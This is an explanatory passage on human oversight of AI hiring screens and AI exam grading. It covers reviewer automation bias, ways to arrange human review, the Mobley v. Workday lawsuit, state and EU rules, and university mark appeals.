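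When the suggested mark was too harsh, the teachers' marks were on average 1.38 points away from the correct one if the suggestion came from a colleague and 1.58 if it came from AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label increased the error by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the suggested mark was too generous, the errors were larger (1.93 points for the colleague and 1.81 for AI), but the label made no clear difference. The headline of Monash University's announcement, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, is too broad, because the effect appeared only for harsh marks and the teachers generally rated the AI less favourably than the colleague.

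The teachers' errors under both labels matter more than the difference between the labels. The teachers could work out the right mark by counting, yet their marks were off by an average of 1.4 to 1.9 points. No group marked the answer without a suggestion, so we can't tell how much of this error the suggestion caused. Real essays don't come with each part labelled right or wrong, which should make a model's errors harder to spot.

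Warning reviewers about AI errors helps somewhat. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports an experiment in which people classified tissue samples in a mock medical task with help from a biased AI. Those warned about AI errors picked up less of its bias but still made more mistakes than people who worked without AI. In the researchers' earlier work, people kept making a biased model's errors after they stopped using it.

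### Four ways to arrange the review

How much a reviewer catches depends on what they read and when they see the model's score. Suppose the bus company's model advances 60 of the 400 applicants for the payroll job and rejects the other 340, and a recruiter needs two minutes to read each résumé.

| Arrangement | Reading time | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The recruiter and the model each score everyone, and a colleague settles the differences | 13.3 hours, plus the colleague's time | Errors the recruiter and the model share |
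| Two models score everyone, and the recruiter reads the applicants they disagree on (say 60) | 2 hours | Errors the two models share |
| The recruiter reads every rejected application | 11.3 hours | Weak applicants whom the model advanced |
| The recruiter scores 100 applications before seeing the model's scores | 3.3 hours | Errors outside those 100 |

Using the model as a second marker works best when a person would have read everything anyway, as with university exams. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) compared an AI agent's marks with a human grader's on 20 handwritten exams, each out of 20. The correlation was 0.97, but the agent averaged 0.68 marks higher, even though it had three rubric files. Given the spread of the differences, its mark would usually fall between about 0.7 below the human's and 2.1 above. That is enough to change a grade, so an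 examiner should reread the exam when the marks differ rather than average them, which would keep half of the agent's upward bias.

Reviewing only disagreements saves the most time, but it misses mistakes that both scorers make. Suppose each of two models wrongly rejects 10 out of 100 good applicants. If both penalize early graduation dates, seven of the ten might be the same for both. The recruiter would review the six applicants whom only one model rejected and never see the seven whom both rejected. Reviewing only disagreements also saves little time when disagreement is common. *When LLMs Help* (2026) found substantial disagreement between a model and teaching assistants who graded mathematical proofs, so someone would have to reread many of the proofs.

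Alternatively, the software can pick out doubtful cases. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) describes a system in which the model proposes marks and flags uncertain or inconsistent ones for the instructor, who stays responsible for the result. These flags, like the spread of repeated scores, can miss errors that the model makes consistently.

Reading every rejection protects the people with the most to lose, but takes nearly as long as reading every application. The recruiter also knows that the model rejected everyone in the pile, which may influence them as the suggested mark may have influenced the Greek teachers. The company could reduce this influence by mixing in some of the 60 advanced applicants without saying which they are. It could instead read a random sample of the rejections. If 5% of the rejections are wrong, a sample of 60 rejections has about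 a 95% chance of including at least one wrong one. The company would then know that the model wrongly rejects some applicants, but it would not have found those outside the sample.

The surest way to keep the model from influencing a reviewer's first judgement is to have the reviewer score first. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, people who chose without advice showed no racial preference, and Vicente and Matute's participants made fewer errors without AI. But none of these experiments had people record a score before seeing the model's, so the benefit of that order is a reasonable guess. The Jobindex recruiters did well in the opposite order, seeing the recommendations before they searched.

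Blind scoring also produces the independent human scores needed to test for bias. For a small employer, it is probably most practical to have reviewers blind-score a random sample of applicants and everyone near the cutoff. The employer should also record how often reviewers overrule the model. If they never do, either the model is excellent or the reviewers aren't checking its scores properly.

### Mobley v. Workday

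It isn't obvious whether the employer or the software company should be held responsible when a biased score keeps someone from getting an interview. The leading American case on this question is *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in 2023 in federal court in California. Derek Mobley, the first named plaintiff, says that employers using Workday's screening tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He alleges discrimination based on race, age and disability.

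Workday was not the employer for those jobs, so Mobley needed another basis for suing it under employment law. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court rejected the argument that Workday was an "employment agency", because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But the court accepted that Workday could be the employers' "agent", since they had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. The court was ruling on a motion to dismiss, when a judge asks only whether the allegations would support a claim if true.

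On 16 May 2025, the court preliminarily certified a nationwide collective action for age discrimination. This allowed the plaintiffs to notify other applicants, who could then choose to join. To belong to the collective, a person must show that Workday's AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them.

On 6 March 2026, Judge Rita Lin held that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law (HR Dive, 2026). Such claims rest on adverse impact, so the plaintiffs don't have to prove intent. Lin dismissed some claims under California law and one plaintiff's disability claim, but gave the plaintiffs a chance to fix them.

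In June, Lin let the revised claims proceed. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that Workday's California headquarters was a sufficient basis for the state claims. A cancer survivor with asthma brought the disability claim, according to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris. The complaint alleges that the software can infer such conditions from gaps in employment and medical leave. Lin dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants because it went beyond the changes she had allowed.

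The plaintiffs then asked to turn more of the case into a class action, according to a September report by Dayton's BIN 1340, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues there is no evidence its AI features ever scored most of those people. It also says applicants reported the same outcomes from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

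No court has decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone or whether Workday is liable. All the rulings so far concern which claims can go forward and who can join them.

Workday's main defence is that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject. The experiments on biased advice weaken this argument in general, because a person can make the final decision and still largely follow the software. But the plaintiffs would have to show that recruiters did this with Workday's tools. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data contained no ages.

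HR Dive also describes a California lawsuit against Eightfold, the company behind Match Score. The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold compiled reports on applicants without their knowledge or consent, using unverified outside sources, and ranked the applicants by "likelihood of success". The case concerns what applicants have a right to know, so the plaintiffs don't need to show a gap between groups.

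### Rules for hiring

Ordinary discrimination law applies to hiring decisions whether or not an employer uses AI. Several American states and cities have added rules, which matter more now that federal agencies are moving to withdraw the guidelines behind the four-fifths rule.

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. Before using an automated tool to screen applicants, an employer must have an independent audit, less than a year old, that compares the tool's results by race and sex. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates who live in the city. The law doesn't limit how much results can differ between groups or require an audit by age or disability. In *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, Mills (2026) reports penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but notes that a state audit in December 2025 criticised the city's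 enforcement.

The city's rules cover a tool only if employers rely on its output alone, give it more weight than any other factor or use it to overrule a human conclusion. An employer can therefore skip the audit by saying that recruiters treat the score as one factor among many. Wilson and colleagues' results suggest that a score can dominate a decision even when the reviewer thinks the score isn't important.

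California's Civil Rights Council rules, in force since October 2025, apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated decision systems. Courts can consider whether an employer tested its system for bias and how good the tests were, and employers must keep the relevant records for four years. By 1 January 2027, businesses must also comply with duties under separate state privacy rules, such as telling people about automated tools that replace human decisions on hiring. Under those rules, a reviewer counts as human involvement only if they understand the output, examine it along with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision.

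Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in hiring in a way that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. Employers there also may not use postcodes as a proxy for a protected group, and must tell people when they use AI for hiring decisions. According to Mills, a Connecticut law in effect since 1 October 2026 prevents employers from citing their use of AI as a defence against a discrimination claim.

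Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that requires employers using high-risk AI systems to take "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination. In March 2026, HR Dive reported that it would take effect at the end of June. The legislature had already postponed it once, so employers should check the current statute for changes.

The EU's AI Act classes systems for recruitment, filtering applications and evaluating candidates as high-risk, as *BiasLab* (2026) notes. Its list also includes systems that evaluate learning outcomes, which covers AI grading. High-risk systems must allow effective human oversight, and the Act specifically mentions reviewers' tendency to rely too much on a system's output. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Employers and universities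 will need to check the amended Act for the date that applies to them.

EU data-protection law gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can be such a decision if the person who receives it relies on it heavily. The rule may therefore still apply to an employer whose recruiters sign off on each rejection but nearly always follow the model.

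Vicente and Matute point out that EU law requires human oversight without defining what makes it adequate or what skills a reviewer needs. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, argue that regulators have also neglected AI's effect on the people making the decisions, and call for more impact assessments. Such an assessment could follow the method of their experiment by giving reviewers deliberately biased advice and counting how often they follow it.

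### Appealing a mark

Universities have long had unusual legal protection for their marks. In England and Wales, the Higher Education Act 2004 keeps matters of academic judgement outside the student complaints scheme. Students can complain that a university broke its own procedures or treated them unfairly, but not simply that an essay deserved a higher mark. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Regents of the University of Michigan v. Ewing* (1985) that judges should respect academic decisions unless a decision departs so far from accepted academic norms that the person responsible evidently did not exercise professional judgement.

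Both rules assume that a qualified person judged the work. If an examiner reads the essay, considers the model's mark and adopts it, the usual protection for academic judgement probably applies. If nobody reads the essay, a student could argue that there was no academic judgement to protect, or that the university broke its own rules on who marks. The outcome would depend on those rules and on what the examiner did, so a university needs a record of the prompt, the model version, the model's mark and any changes.

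A university also has to be able to explain a mark. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes the inability to explain a grade as an especially frustrating feature of these systems in schools. An explanation the model writes after scoring may not give the real reason for the score, so an examiner should be able to justify the mark by pointing to the rubric and passages in the essay.

The EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. Students in the EU can already request some of the evidence, because the Court of Justice held in *Nowak* (2017) that exam answers and an examiner's comments on them are the candidate's personal data. The same reasoning seems to cover comments written by a model.

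The reviewer of an appeal should mark the work again without seeing the first mark, because knowing it may lead them to give a mark too close to it. Even a good appeals process can't replace a bias test, because students rarely appeal marks that are too high, and those who don't know the system may not appeal marks that are too low.

### The case for these tools and the objections

Employers' main argument for AI screening is the volume of applications. Wilson and colleagues cite a company that reported saving over £1 million and cutting its hiring time by 90% with AI screening, although the figures come from HireVue, which sells such tools. Workday told HR Dive that its products help customers handle "an ever-increasing volume of applicants" and that its AI tools aren't trained to identify race, age or disability. The bus company's figures weaken the volume argument, because the tool saves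 two hours out of thirteen if a recruiter reads all the rejected applications. Most of the savings therefore come from not reading them.

The argument for using AI in university grading is that it could save teachers time and make grading more consistent. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (2025) cites an estimate that grading and feedback take up 40% of teaching time. It also cites extensive evidence of racial and gender bias among human teachers, and proposes using AI alongside instructors to make grading fairer.

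Feedback is an easier use of AI to start with than marking, because a poor comment does less harm than a wrong grade. The University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can't replace them* describes a randomised trial with 354 economics students and 11 teaching assistants. The AI drafted comments on the students' essays, and the teaching assistants could accept, edit or reject them.

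Applicants object that they often don't know whether software scored them, which makes a rejection hard to challenge. In the dispute over who belongs in the Workday collective, for example, people have to prove that the software screened them before they can argue that it was unfair. Students' willingness to trust AI marks depends on transparency and consistency, according to research cited in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026).

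Many teachers object to AI grading on moral grounds. The Greek teachers' average willingness to let AI grade was −1.0 on a scale from −5 to 5. About three-quarters of the comments expressing reservations were about moral or ethical problems, mostly that AI can't take account of a student's circumstances, such as illness, learning difficulties or abuse at home. Making the model more accurate would not resolve this objection. But teachers who adjust marks for circumstances they happen to know about may be unfair to other students, and a school can instead allow for illness through a separate process.

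In 2024, the Trades Union Congress, which represents most British unions, published a draft bill that would give people the right to a human review and a personal explanation of high-risk AI decisions at work. Reviews on request would cost an employer much less than reviewing every rejection, but they would help only applicants who knew that AI had been involved.
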